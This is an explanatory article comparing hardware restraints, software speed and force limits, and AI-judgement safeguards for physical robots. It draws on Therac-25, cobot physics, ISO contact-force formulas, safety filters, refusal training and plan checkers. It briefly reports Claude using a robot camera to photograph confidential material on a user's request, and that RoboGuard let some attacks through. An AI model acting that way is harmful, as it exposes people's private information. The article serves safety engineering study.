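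A breakaway joint gives way completely at a set load, when a pin snaps or a magnetic coupling separates. Manufacturers use these joints to protect expensive tools as well as people. Once the joint has given way, it offers no more protection until someone resets it, and the part that comes off may fall on somebody.

### What the stop button is connected to

Emergency stop buttons that look alike can be wired differently. In the traditional design, current flows through the button's closed contacts to a relay that supplies the motors. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, the relay opens and the motors lose power. A broken wire has the same effect, so people notice the fault when the robot won't start.

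Other buttons only send a stop request to the control program. We can tell the two kinds apart by asking what would happen if the robot's computer froze just before someone pressed the button.

| Type of stop | If the computer has frozen | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Button wired into the motors' power circuit | The motors lose power | The motors lose power |
| Radio button whose constant signal keeps a relay closed | The motors lose power | The motors lose power |
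| Button that sends a message to the control program | The robot may keep moving | The button does nothing |
| Word or gesture that the control program must recognise | The robot may keep moving | The command does nothing |

A wired stop can cut power to the motors immediately, which engineers call a category 0 stop, or after the controller has slowed the robot down, which they call a category 1 stop. A category 1 stop puts less strain on the machine and often shortens the stopping distance, but a robust design needs a separate timer that cuts the power even if the controller fails to slow the robot.

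Some stops deliberately leave the power on. The robot maker ROBOTIS explains in *Emergency Stop Button* (2026) that its button halts all the drive motors but maintains torque so that the robot does not slide down a slope. Unless a mechanical brake provides that torque, some electronics must keep feeding current to the motors after the stop. Cutting power suits a two-legged robot even less, because the robot would fall over, as Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* points out. A stop that bypasses the electronics is therefore harder to build for robots that depend more on power to stay safe.

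### Therac-25

The best-known evidence for keeping hardware safeguards comes from medicine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what went wrong.

The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a filter spread out the radiation. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received far too much radiation.

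The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against this combination. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on the computer to check the setup. The Therac-25 treated thousands of patients over several years without problems, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015).

Two patients at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in 1986, each after an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The program missed the correction in part of its setup, so the beam and the turntable no longer matched.

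The Therac-20's software contained the same error as the Therac-25's. Leveson and Turner report that a physicist at the University of Chicago noticed fuses and breakers tripping on his Therac-20 whenever a new group of students began using it. The students' unusual edits were triggering the error, and the protective circuits were shutting the machine down. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the hardware kept it from harming patients.

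A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. The program added one to a number each time it ran a setup routine, and skipped a check of the turntable if that number was zero. The number was stored in a single byte, which can hold 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a key at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

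The two programming errors were unrelated, but an interlock that blocked the strong beam whenever the turntable was out of position would have protected against both, even if its designer knew about neither. The main lesson for robots is that a good restraint responds to the dangerous condition itself, so it also works against faults that nobody has found yet. The case also shows that a good safety record with hardware interlocks in place is little evidence of how safe the software would be without them.

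The Therac-25 accidents do not show that hardware is reliable in general. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch that reported the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the failure. The interlocks on the Therac-20 also masked a software error, although blown fuses might have led someone to it years earlier. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the accidents were never officially investigated, so information about how AECL developed and tested the software is incomplete.

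Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents stem from errors in the requirements rather than in the code, for instance when designers overlook a situation the machine will encounter. An interlock designer can overlook the same situation. The Therac-25's dangerous condition was easy to state, and switching off the beam was always safe. But nobody can list every dangerous condition for a robot that hands over coffee, and stopping it is not always safe.

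Not all manufacturers have returned to independent hardware. Revisiting the case three decades later in *The Therac-25*, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such backups may no longer have the independence that made them useful.

### A robot that can steer but not push

Leaving out the motors that would drive a robot is one way to avoid having to stop it. Peshkin and Colgate (1996), in *"Cobots" work with people*, introduced such a machine at Northwestern University, the cobot (short for collaborative robot). A person supplies all the power that moves it, and the computer controls only the direction. They suggested it for surgery and car assembly, where a conventional robot strong enough for the task would be too dangerous to touch.

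*Cobots* (Wannasuphoprasit, Akella and colleagues, 1998) describes the simplest version, a single wheel with a handle. A motor can steer the wheel, as handlebars steer a bicycle, but no motor makes it roll. The wheel rolls easily in the direction it points and resists being pushed sideways.

In open space, the computer makes the cobot feel free to move. It measures how hard the person is pushing sideways and turns the wheel to follow. A free object of mass m would accelerate sideways at F/m under a sideways force F. A wheel rolling at speed v that turns at a rate of ω accelerates sideways at vω, so the computer sets

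ω = F/(mv).

For a mass of 30 kg, a sideways push of 15 N and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the wheel should turn at 1 radian per second. At 0.05 m/s it has to turn at 10 radians per second, and at a standstill the formula gives an infinite rate, so the controller needs another rule for starting from rest.

The cobot can also guide the person along a boundary that exists only in software, such as a line that keeps a car part clear of the bodywork. When the wheel reaches the line, the computer points it along the line and stops turning it in response to pushes towards the far side. The boundary feels like a solid wall, but the resistance comes from the wheel's grip on the floor, not from a motor. If the wheel carries 30 kg and the coefficient of friction is 0.7, it can resist about 206 N (0.7 × 30 × 9.81) before it skids.

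*Cobot Control* (Wannasuphoprasit, Gillespie and colleagues, 1997) calls such a joint nonholonomic, which means that it restricts the direction the machine can move at each moment but not the places it can eventually reach. A car, for example, cannot move sideways into a parking space, but the driver can steer it there.

The same principle works for more complicated movements. Scooter, a cobot with three steered wheels, can reach any position on the floor and face in any direction, but at any moment it can move along only one path. *Cobot Architecture* (Peshkin, Colgate and colleagues, 2001) shows that this is true of all cobots, however many dimensions they work in. The computer chooses the path, and the person decides whether to move along it and how fast. Scooter jams if its wheels point in conflicting directions.

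A passive cobot gets its energy to move from the person pushing it, so on a level floor it cannot start moving by itself, whatever its software does. This physical limit is stronger than a brake because there is nothing to stop until a person pushes. Software still sets the position of the virtual wall, however, so a bug could steer a person's push towards a colleague. If the person lets go, a 30 kg cobot carrying a 40 kg load at 1 m/s still has 35 J of kinetic energy. The machine can also roll down a slope.

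The meaning of "cobot" soon began to change. Peshkin and Colgate (1999) wrote in *Cobots* that the machines "add little or no power", which already allowed for some power. In slides from the same year, also titled *Cobots*, Peshkin, Colgate and Wannasuphoprasit (1999) listed guidance and power assistance, needed to counteract gravity, as two forms of intelligent help for workers. Control.com's *Collaborative Robots* uses the word for robot arms with added safety features. Mind Matters (2021) says many cobots are full industrial robots with speed and force limits that users can switch off to get more performance. The original machine's guarantee does not extend to these arms.

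### ThreeHalves

ThreeHalves is a recent attempt to give a powerful robot stops that work outside its software. The Californian start-up Satyress is developing it for forestry and disaster work. The robot has a human-like torso on four legs, stands just under 7 feet (2.1 m) tall and weighs 240 lb (109 kg). It has no hands, but can carry tools such as a chainsaw. A person who keeps it within sight steers it by joystick.

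*Newsweek* reported on the robot in July 2026, in an article that ChinaTechNews republished as *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026). The article drew on Satyress's website, which describes fail-safe brakes, pins that lock the joints, and air reservoirs that a bystander can pierce to stop the robot. Satyress also says that a standard American doorway would slow the robot considerably, that the robot cannot turn around in some narrow hallways, and that larger horns would prevent it from fitting through pedestrian doors.

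The pin locks work on the same principle as a spring-closed brake. Air pressure holds them open, so losing the air locks every joint, whether the cause is a leak, a knife or a bullet. In *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top*, a company representative told The Debrief that no software or control system can be guaranteed free of control problems, and that puncturing a reservoir from a distance locks the robot without necessarily ruining it. The robot also has an emergency stop button on its stomach. Electronics For You describes a raised-palm gesture as the first way to halt the robot and the air-operated brakes as a backup in case the electronics fail.

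Four legs make it easier to lock a robot's joints safely. 80 Level's *This Robot Is Supposed to Be a Rescuer* quotes Satyress's claim that friction brakes in the joints let the robot stand without using power, and that its body is more stable than a two-legged one if motor control fails. NASA's *Public Safety* describes RoboSimian, an earlier rescue robot that also has brakes in its joint actuators.

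The scheme has some weaknesses. Locking the joints does not switch off a petrol chainsaw, and anyone reaching for the stomach button would have to come within range of the saw. Shooting a reservoir may endanger other people. A pin can lock a joint only where it lines up with a hole, and stopping the limb abruptly puts a heavy load on the pin. A robot that locks with one leg in the air could still topple.

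No working ThreeHalves exists to test any of this. Satyress told The Debrief that it was not yet a functional robot, that the company was testing individual components, and that a commercial version was more than two years away. The founder told FOX Weather, for *Meet Threehalves*, that a team of two was still developing the lower half. Newsbeast's *Viral το τρομακτικό ρομπότ-«κένταυρος» με αλυσοπρίονο*, reporting an interview with the *New York Post*, says that the prototype has no working legs. ThreeHalves is therefore a useful example of how a maker might plan for software failure, but it provides no evidence that the plan works.

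### A stop command that nobody can update

Elon Musk has proposed building a stop into Tesla's Optimus robot. In an interview that TED (2022) recorded on 6 April 2022, he said it would be important for the robot to carry its own read-only memory (ROM) chip, which nobody could change by remote update. The robot would stop if anyone said "stop stop stop", as Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* reports.

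Such a chip would prevent a hacker or a faulty update from removing the command remotely. It would be a true hardware stop only if it had its own microphone and its own means of cutting or limiting motor power. If it passed the command to the main computer, a crash or a malicious update there could keep the command from working, even with the chip unchanged. Tesla also could not fix the chip's speech recognition by remote update if it failed to recognize the command from a child or a frightened person, or if a television triggered it.

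Quartz reported that Musk was "implementing" these features, but he said only that he thought they would be important. Neither Tesla nor any other manufacturer appears to have announced a robot with such a chip. Optimus is not yet on sale, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk now expects the first customer deliveries in late 2027. For now, Tesla uses the much older precaution of keeping the Optimus robots in its factories within tightly controlled areas under close supervision. Clubic's *Tesla : des employés ont rechigné à former les robots humanoïdes Optimus* reports that the company does this because Optimus behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

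## The case for a strong body held to speed and force limits by software

A weak motor or a fence imposes the same limit all the time, so the designer has to set it for the most vulnerable person and the worst moment. Supporters of software limits object that this wastes much of a robot's ability. The coffee arm should move gently when it hands someone a cup, but it could work several times faster while the room is empty. Supporters would build a strong body and have software lower its speed and force limits when people come near, depending on who those people are and what the robot is doing.

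Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, agree that acceptable limits depend on the user and the setting. Contact near a premature baby's head or airway, for example, requires evidence specific to that vulnerability. They also warn that a robot that only avoids contact may halt or back away so often that nobody can work with it.

A program that varies the limit has to choose the right value for each situation and then keep the arm within it. Engineers have much more experience with enforcing limits than with choosing them.

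### Safety-rated monitoring

A robot's ordinary controller works out the arm's speed from position sensors in the joints. A safety-rated monitor repeats the calculation separately, usually on two channels with their own processors and sensor readings. Each channel compares the speed with the limit, and either one can stop the robot. The robot also stops if the channels' results differ by more than a small tolerance, because at least one channel must be wrong. Force monitoring works the same way, using readings from torque sensors or motor currents.

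The monitor also tests its own stopping circuits at regular intervals, because comparing the channels does not reveal every fault. For example, a relay whose contacts have welded together looks normal until it has to open.

Suppose each of the monitor's two channels develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours, and a test every 10 hours finds it. If the faults are independent, both channels will be faulty at the same time about once in 10 million hours. But if one fault in fifty disables both channels, perhaps through overheating or a shared programming error, these shared faults alone will disable the monitor once in 500,000 hours. The monitor would then miss performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Designers therefore try to make the channels different as well as separate.

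The monitor reacts only after the arm has exceeded its limit. If a fault accelerates the arm at 10 m/s² and the monitor takes 30 milliseconds to respond, the arm gains another 0.3 m/s before it starts to slow down. The limit has to be low enough to allow for this. Someone could also change the limit, and ISO 10218-1:2025 includes cybersecurity requirements such as configuration protection, which SGS assessed on a Dobot robot arm in February 2026.

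A monitor can also reduce the speed limit as a person approaches, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. A scanner measures the distance to the person, and the robot must be able to stop before they meet. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1.5 m/s, which takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 m and the arm about 0.38 m, so the robot has to begin its stop when they are at least 1.02 m apart, plus a margin for measurement errors. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes in 0.1 seconds, about 0.4 m plus the margin is enough.

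This method can't cover the handover of the coffee, because the robot has to come very close to the person. If contact is possible, the software needs to limit how hard the arm can hit.

### The contact limit of ISO/TS 15066

ISO/TS 15066, which lists how much force the human body can take, provides such a limit. ISO has since moved it, unchanged, into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025. Riccardo Zanella and two colleagues at the University of Twente explain the derivation step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

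The calculation treats the robot as an effective mass m_R moving at speed v, and the body part as a mass m_H at rest. Between them is a spring of stiffness k, which represents the soft tissue. The arm compresses the tissue until both masses move at the same speed. Since momentum is conserved, that speed is

v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

The force is greatest at this moment. The two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision, and the difference is ½μv², where

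μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part, and it is always smaller than either of them. The missing energy is now in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk).

For the chest, ISO's table gives a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, an effective mass of 40 kg and a permitted force of 140 N in sustained contact or 280 N in a brief impact. Cutting the robot's effective mass from 15 kg to 3 kg lowers the reduced mass, μ, from 10.9 kg to 2.8 kg and raises the arm's speed limit from 0.54 m/s to 1.06 m/s.

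The table below adds the coffee arm with each of its two gearboxes. It also shows the limit when the person's back is against a wall. The chest then cannot move away, so the robot's mass replaces μ and the lower force of 140 N applies.

| Robot's effective mass | Permitted speed, chest free to move | Permitted speed, back against a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 4.7 kg (coffee arm, 100:1 gear) | 0.86 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
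| 3 kg | 1.06 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| 0.7 kg (coffee arm, 10:1 gear) | 2.1 m/s | 1.06 m/s |

A lighter arm may therefore move faster under the same rule. This gives people who favour software limits a reason to want low mass and low gearing, even if they reject weak motors. Software can help a little when an arm has more joints than it needs. Such an arm can often reach the same point in several postures, and the controller can choose the one with the lowest effective mass in the direction of a likely collision.

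With a very heavy robot, μ approaches 40 kg, the mass of the person's chest, so the permitted speed never falls below 0.28 m/s as long as the person can move away. But the formula covers only the first peak of force, after which a heavy robot still has most of its energy and can push the person over or into something.

### Where the numbers come from

The force limits come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Other measurements came from earlier recommendations by German accident insurers. None of this work covered sudden blows, so ISO allowed for them by doubling the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the face, skull and forehead.

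Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits are probably cautious for people like those in the study. They are much weaker evidence of what is safe for toddlers or frail patients, whom a household robot is likely to meet. ISO acknowledges that the data are limited and that it may revise the values.

Zanella and colleagues examine several assumptions behind the formula. One is ISO's assumption that the collision is completely inelastic, meaning that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Real collisions involve some rebound, but this happens after the force has peaked, so it does not change the speed limit.

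For sustained contact with a trapped body part, ISO lowers the permitted force, but its formula for permitted speed still includes the body part's effective mass, as if the part could move away. This makes the permitted speed too high by a factor of √((m_R + m_H)/m_H), where m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With a 15 kg robot, the factor is 1.2 for the chest but 2.9 for a forearm, which ISO counts as 2 kg. A robot that complies with the formula could therefore hit a forearm lying on a table nearly three times too fast.

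ISO also estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its payload. This estimate is often too high, which slows the robot unnecessarily. In some postures it is too low, and the robot may then move faster than is safe.

The contact area adds another uncertainty. The tabulated forces are based on a contact area of about 1 cm² or less. A rounded surface spreads the force and may justify a higher limit, while the corner of a tool concentrates it. According to Zanella and colleagues, doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed when pressure is the limiting factor. They found no controllers that actively manage this area during contact, so a robot that picks up a screwdriver may keep the speed limit it had with an empty, padded hand.

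### The cost of not knowing whom the robot might hit

The Twente team calculated how much speed a robot loses when its controller has little information about its surroundings. They used a computer model of the Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint research arm, and averaged the permitted speed over many positions and directions. If a person can move away and the controller has the arm's true effective mass, the average is 2.2 m/s for the hands, 1.5 m/s for the chest and 0.22 m/s for the face.

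A controller that cannot detect which body part is in the way must use the speed limit for the face. If that limit must also allow for trapping and is calculated from ISO's estimate of the robot's mass, it falls to 0.10 m/s. At that speed a 0.6 m reach takes six seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds at the chest limit. These figures are calculated, not measured on a production line, and they leave out the time a real arm needs to accelerate. Still, the more than tenfold difference is the best argument for letting software adjust the limit.

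In the ISO model, the force of a blow rises in proportion to its speed. If a camera mistakes a face for a chest and the arm moves at the average chest limit, it hits the face about seven times too hard. A program may raise the limit only as far as the reliability of its perception justifies, so the camera and the software that interprets its images become part of the safety system. The Twente team reports that most industrial installations do not use such adaptive systems, partly because the technology is not yet reliable enough and partly because smaller firms prefer something simpler and cheaper.

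### Detecting a collision

A robot can also detect contact and react to it. The controller uses a model of the arm to predict the torque each joint needs to hold the arm up and move it. If the measured torque differs from the prediction, something may be pushing on the arm. For example, a 10 N push at the tip of the 0.5 m coffee arm changes the joint torque by 5 N m.

An error in the model can look like a collision. If the arm picks up a 1 kg object that the model does not include, the torque changes by about 5 N m. The engineer has to set the threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms, so the robot will miss gentle contacts. Friction in a gearbox makes this worse, so arms with low gear ratios can usually sense contact more accurately.

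Robots often detect a collision too late to reduce the force of the first impact. In the ISO model, the force peaks after a time of (π/2)√(μ/k), or about 33 milliseconds when the 15 kg robot hits a chest. If the controller detects the contact after 5 milliseconds and immediately reverses a motor that can pull back with 40 N, the arm, initially moving at 0.54 m/s, slows by less than 0.08 m/s before the peak. This is one of the few situations in which a stronger motor makes a robot safer. A motor that could pull back with 400 N could in principle stop the arm in time, although real motors take a few milliseconds to build up force.

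Detection is more useful against clamping, because a trapped hand may stay in contact for seconds. That gives the controller plenty of time to release the pressure, provided it moves the arm in the right direction.

### Energy budgets

Another method uses an "energy tank" to limit the energy that the controller can put into the arm. The tank is a number in the program that goes down whenever the motors do work on the arm. When it reaches zero, the controller may no longer add energy. If the tank starts at or below the energy that the tissue can safely absorb, the motors cannot give the arm enough energy for a harmful blow, whichever path it takes.

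Software limits suit robots that learn their movements. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment in which a controller learned by trial and error to do its task within a set energy budget. An energy tank, the software that enforced this budget, sat between the controller and the motors, so the designers did not need to predict the robot's movements.

Choosing the size of the energy budget is difficult. For a brief blow to the chest, the tissue limit is 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 J. Lifting a 300 g cup by 0.4 m takes 1.2 J, and raising the centre of the 2 kg arm by 0.2 m takes another 3.9 J. A tank limited to 1.6 J would run out before the arm delivered the cup, unless the program accounted for gravity separately or refilled the tank along the way. A very large tank avoids the interruption, but it also allows the controller to make a dangerous movement.

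An energy budget does not limit every kind of harm. A motor that presses on a trapped hand without moving does no mechanical work, so it uses none of the budget even though the person is in pain. Some controllers therefore also limit the energy stored in the arm's simulated springs, which reduces the force after impact. Others limit power, because even a modest amount of energy can cause a hazardous movement if the motors release it all at once.

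### Control barrier functions

Safety filters often use a method called a control barrier function to decide how much to change a command. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter then requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. In words, h may not fall faster than α times its current value. As h shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall. If the condition always holds, h can never drop below its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

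Suppose the coffee arm must stay at least 0.2 m from a person's face and α is 2 per second. Then h is the distance to the face minus 0.2 m. At a distance of 1.2 m, h is 1 m and the arm may approach at up to 2 m/s. At 0.45 m, the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.2 m the arm has to stop.

The filter chooses the command closest to the original that meets this condition. If u₀ is the command from the planner or AI model, the filter solves for the u that minimises |u − u₀|² subject to the limit on dh/dt. At 0.45 m, if the command is to move at 1 m/s towards the face and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the face to 0.5 m/s. It leaves the sideways speed unchanged because sideways movement does not bring the arm closer.

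The designer can also define h as the permitted kinetic energy minus the current kinetic energy, which makes the condition a limit on motor power. With α at 10 per second, an arm 1 J below its energy limit may receive at most 10 W. Unlike Japan's fixed 80 W threshold, this limit falls as the arm speeds up and rises as it slows down.

A larger α lets the arm work faster close to people but requires harder braking. In the distance example, an arm approaching at the highest permitted speed v must slow down at a rate of αv. At 1 m/s, that rate is 2 m/s² if α is 2 and 10 m/s² if α is 10. A weak motor or a heavy load may make it impossible to brake at the higher rate.

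The mathematical guarantee also assumes that a suitable command exists. Suppose the arm is 0.45 m from someone who walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. Since the distance may shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 1.1 m/s or faster. If a wall blocks it, no command meets the condition, and the designer needs another plan, such as making the arm go limp.

Pagliarani and colleagues note that filters can have this problem when they act only at the edge of the safe region, and may then intervene abruptly or make the robot much less useful. They recommend that the planner account for safety from the start, so that the filter rarely has to intervene.

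More fundamentally, they point out that guarantees about contact forces depend on models of contact and injury. A filter can prove that the arm will stay below 0.54 m/s, but this protects the chest only if ISO's figures for mass, stiffness and pain apply to the person in front of the robot. The filter also needs to know where the person is, and if the camera misses a face, h does not account for it.

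Pagliarani's team proposes that robots account for this uncertainty. For each action, the robot would predict its safety margin, which for contact force is 1 − F/F_max. A blow of 210 N against a limit of 280 N has a margin of 0.25. The robot would then calculate a cautious lower bound, set so that the real margin should fall below it in no more than a chosen share of test trials. It would take the action only if that bound was positive, and otherwise switch to a fallback. This should catch a model that is overconfident under the test conditions, but someone still has to choose tests that resemble the homes and people the robot will encounter.

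Pagliarani and colleagues also recommend smooth surfaces, low inertia and compliance alongside active control, because these features can make a blow less severe if collision avoidance fails.

### The Figure lawsuit

If a strong robot relies on software for safety, people also have to trust the company that writes and maintains that software. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

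According to the complaint, as summarised in Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a human skull. Gruendel also claims that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash into a steel refrigerator door. He says that executives "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors, the same month the company closed a large funding round.

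Figure denies the allegations. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his "falsehoods" in court, according to Thubron in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. As of early October 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the claims, and neither side appears to have announced a settlement.

A robot strong enough for heavy work may be able to fracture a skull if nothing restrains it, so the alleged force would not by itself show that software limits had failed. The refrigerator incident would be more relevant, because it would mean the limits failed during a malfunction. The claim about the safety plan, if true, would show another weakness of this approach, which is that a company can cut back its work on software safeguards shortly before a launch while the robot remains just as strong.

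### Safety controllers for humanoids

A humanoid needs a safety controller that can stop it without making it fall. Agility Robotics did not achieve this at first with Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that it added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost communication with that controller.

Agility has since given Digit a category 1 stop, which slows the robot before cutting the power, and a safety controller that meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The German company Neura Robotics takes another approach with its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1. After a fault, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself rather than toppling over, the company's founder told the *Wall Street Journal* in an article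 republished by Mint.

In June 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, a safety platform for humanoids and other robots. It combines the IGX Thor computer with safety software, and NVIDIA says Agility is building both into the system Digit uses to detect people. Amit Goel, who runs robotics partnerships and products at NVIDIA, told the *Journal* that the system can stop a robot when conditions are unsafe and let it continue when they are safe. He said the safety program and the program that does the work need to exchange information often.

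That exchange could prevent many needless stops. It also makes it harder to keep the two programs independent, because a corrupted message or a fault in shared hardware could affect both. Separate processors like Sprout's reduce the risk from shared hardware.

FORT Robotics, a company in Philadelphia, makes controllers and software that combine information from several sources, including sensors mounted around the workplace. They can send a humanoid a person's location and pose. A wall camera can detect someone hidden behind the robot's own arm, and it can keep working if the robot's sensors fail.

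No outside body appears to have certified the complete Halos system for use in humanoids yet. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *NVIDIA releases Halos, a full-stack safety system for robotics*, reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland is inspecting IGX Thor and the Halos software to see whether they are ready for certification. One part of the software, Halos Core, already has a certificate, but under ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles. NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory that prepares systems for certification by outside bodies, according to Ynetnews' *Nvidia unveils end-to-end safety system for robotics and physical AI*.

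In September 2026, TÜV Rheinland certified the electrical, mechanical and functional safety of the A3 Ultra, a humanoid from the Chinese company AGIBOT, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026). A functional safety certificate covers particular functions, such as an emergency stop, and does not establish that people can safely work within the robot's reach.

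SGS-TÜV Saar, another German testing company, says that humanoids have no harmonised safety standards yet and assesses them against general standards for machines and control systems. ISO expects to publish a standard by mid-2028 for robots that can lose their balance. According to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics Sharpens Safety Focus*, Agility hopes to sell robots in early 2027 that can work close to people. Its robots still work inside a Plexiglas cage at one car-parts factory.

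## The case for relying on the AI model's own judgement

People who want robots to rely on the AI model's judgement point to harms that take hardly any force. For example, the coffee arm could hand a knife to a toddler while a safety filter kept it within every speed and force limit in ISO's table. To prevent such harms, they argue, a robot has to understand what it is holding, who is nearby and what is likely to happen next.

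### Harms that need little force

In each row of the table below, the robot makes almost the same movement in the harmless case and the harmful one. The forces are rough estimates for everyday objects.

| Movement | Force needed | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a 100 g knife | 1 N | To a cook | To a toddler |
| Pour out 250 ml of bleach | 2.5 N | Into an empty bucket | Into a beaker of acid |
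| Roll away an empty 15 kg wheelchair | 2 to 3 N | Into storage, at its owner's request | Out of its owner's reach |
| Photograph a sheet of paper | None | A recipe | A confidential letter |

Fauna limits Sprout's fingertips to 12 N, which is enough force for every row. A limit low enough to stop the robot from lifting the knife would also stop it from laying the table. A speed limit does not help, because bleach reacts with acid however slowly the robot pours it.

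The last row resembles a real experiment. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, by the Physical AI Safety Institute, reports that Anthropic's model Claude steered a robot and used its camera to photograph confidential material when a user asked.

An instruction may sound harmless even when carrying it out could be dangerous. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) asks a simulated robot to clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free space is a child's toy box. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call such dangers semantic hazards because they depend on what an action means. They point out that a robot can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water.

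### How developers try to build in judgement

Developers can train a model to refuse hazardous tasks by including refusals in its training data. *HazardArena* (2026) tested this with π0, a robot foundation model, on a Franka Panda arm. The tests covered five kinds of task, each with safe instructions and a matching unsafe one, with 100 trials per condition. When trained on safe tasks only, the model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. With refusals in the training data, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the hazardous ones. In the task of handing things to a baby, unsafe handovers fell from 82% to zero, while safe ones fell from 89% to 83%. Five kinds of task are too few to show whether the refusals would extend to other hazards.

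Written rules are quicker to change than physical limits. A developer can adapt them to a home with a baby or a laboratory with acids by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. A list of specific bans omits any danger its writer did not think of, while a general rule such as "do not endanger people" relies on the model to recognise the danger.

A second model can check what the first one proposes. Zhu and colleagues put three such checks between an AI planner and the robot. The first reviews the user's instruction and the current camera images, the second reviews each movement before it starts, and the third reviews operations that the robot cannot undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. Each check returns a score between 0 and 1, and the robot proceeds only if the score exceeds a set threshold. Repeated checks help with hazards that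 arise during a task. In one test, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in it.

A general-purpose AI model needed about 20 seconds for each of these checks, and a task required ten or more, which added over three minutes. Zhu's team therefore used a faster kind of model that returns only a score or a choice. Without the checks, the six leading models they tested had harm rates between 9% and 77%, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The checks lowered the rate for all six, and for four of them it fell to zero on a physical robot, though that trial had only 13 tasks. The planner and the checks also rely on the same written policy, so a hazard that the policy overlooks might get past all of them.

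Another method turns rules into constraints that a safety filter can enforce. Suppose the coffee arm must not carry hot drinks over people. The AI model labels the cup as hot and a nearby shape as a person's head. A program then turns these labels into a constraint, such as keeping the two at least 0.3 m apart horizontally. The filter can enforce this constraint reliably, but if the model mistakes the coffee for cold water, the filter has no constraint to enforce. Some rules, such as not taking away something a person needs, are also hard to put into an equation.

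Engineers write rules about order and timing in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the gripper never opens while the knife is above the toy box". RoboGuard, a system from the University of Pennsylvania, has an AI model write such statements for the robot's surroundings and then checks the robot's plan against them. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) compared several plan checkers on 70 test cases. RoboGuard let 10% of the attacks through and completed 73% of the tasks. The paper's own method, RuleGraph, stopped every attack and completed every task, but its developers ran the comparison and may not have tested it as hard as outsiders would.

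### Recognising danger and keeping to the body's limits

All of these methods need a model that can recognise danger. In September 2025, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this ability in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, using a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. They tested three model families: Google DeepMind's own Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

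The team took reports from American hospital emergency departments and used AI models to turn them into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested has to name the likeliest injury, judge how severe it would be, and say whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk. Five people answered the same questions about each scenario, and the team discarded scenarios where they disagreed too much.

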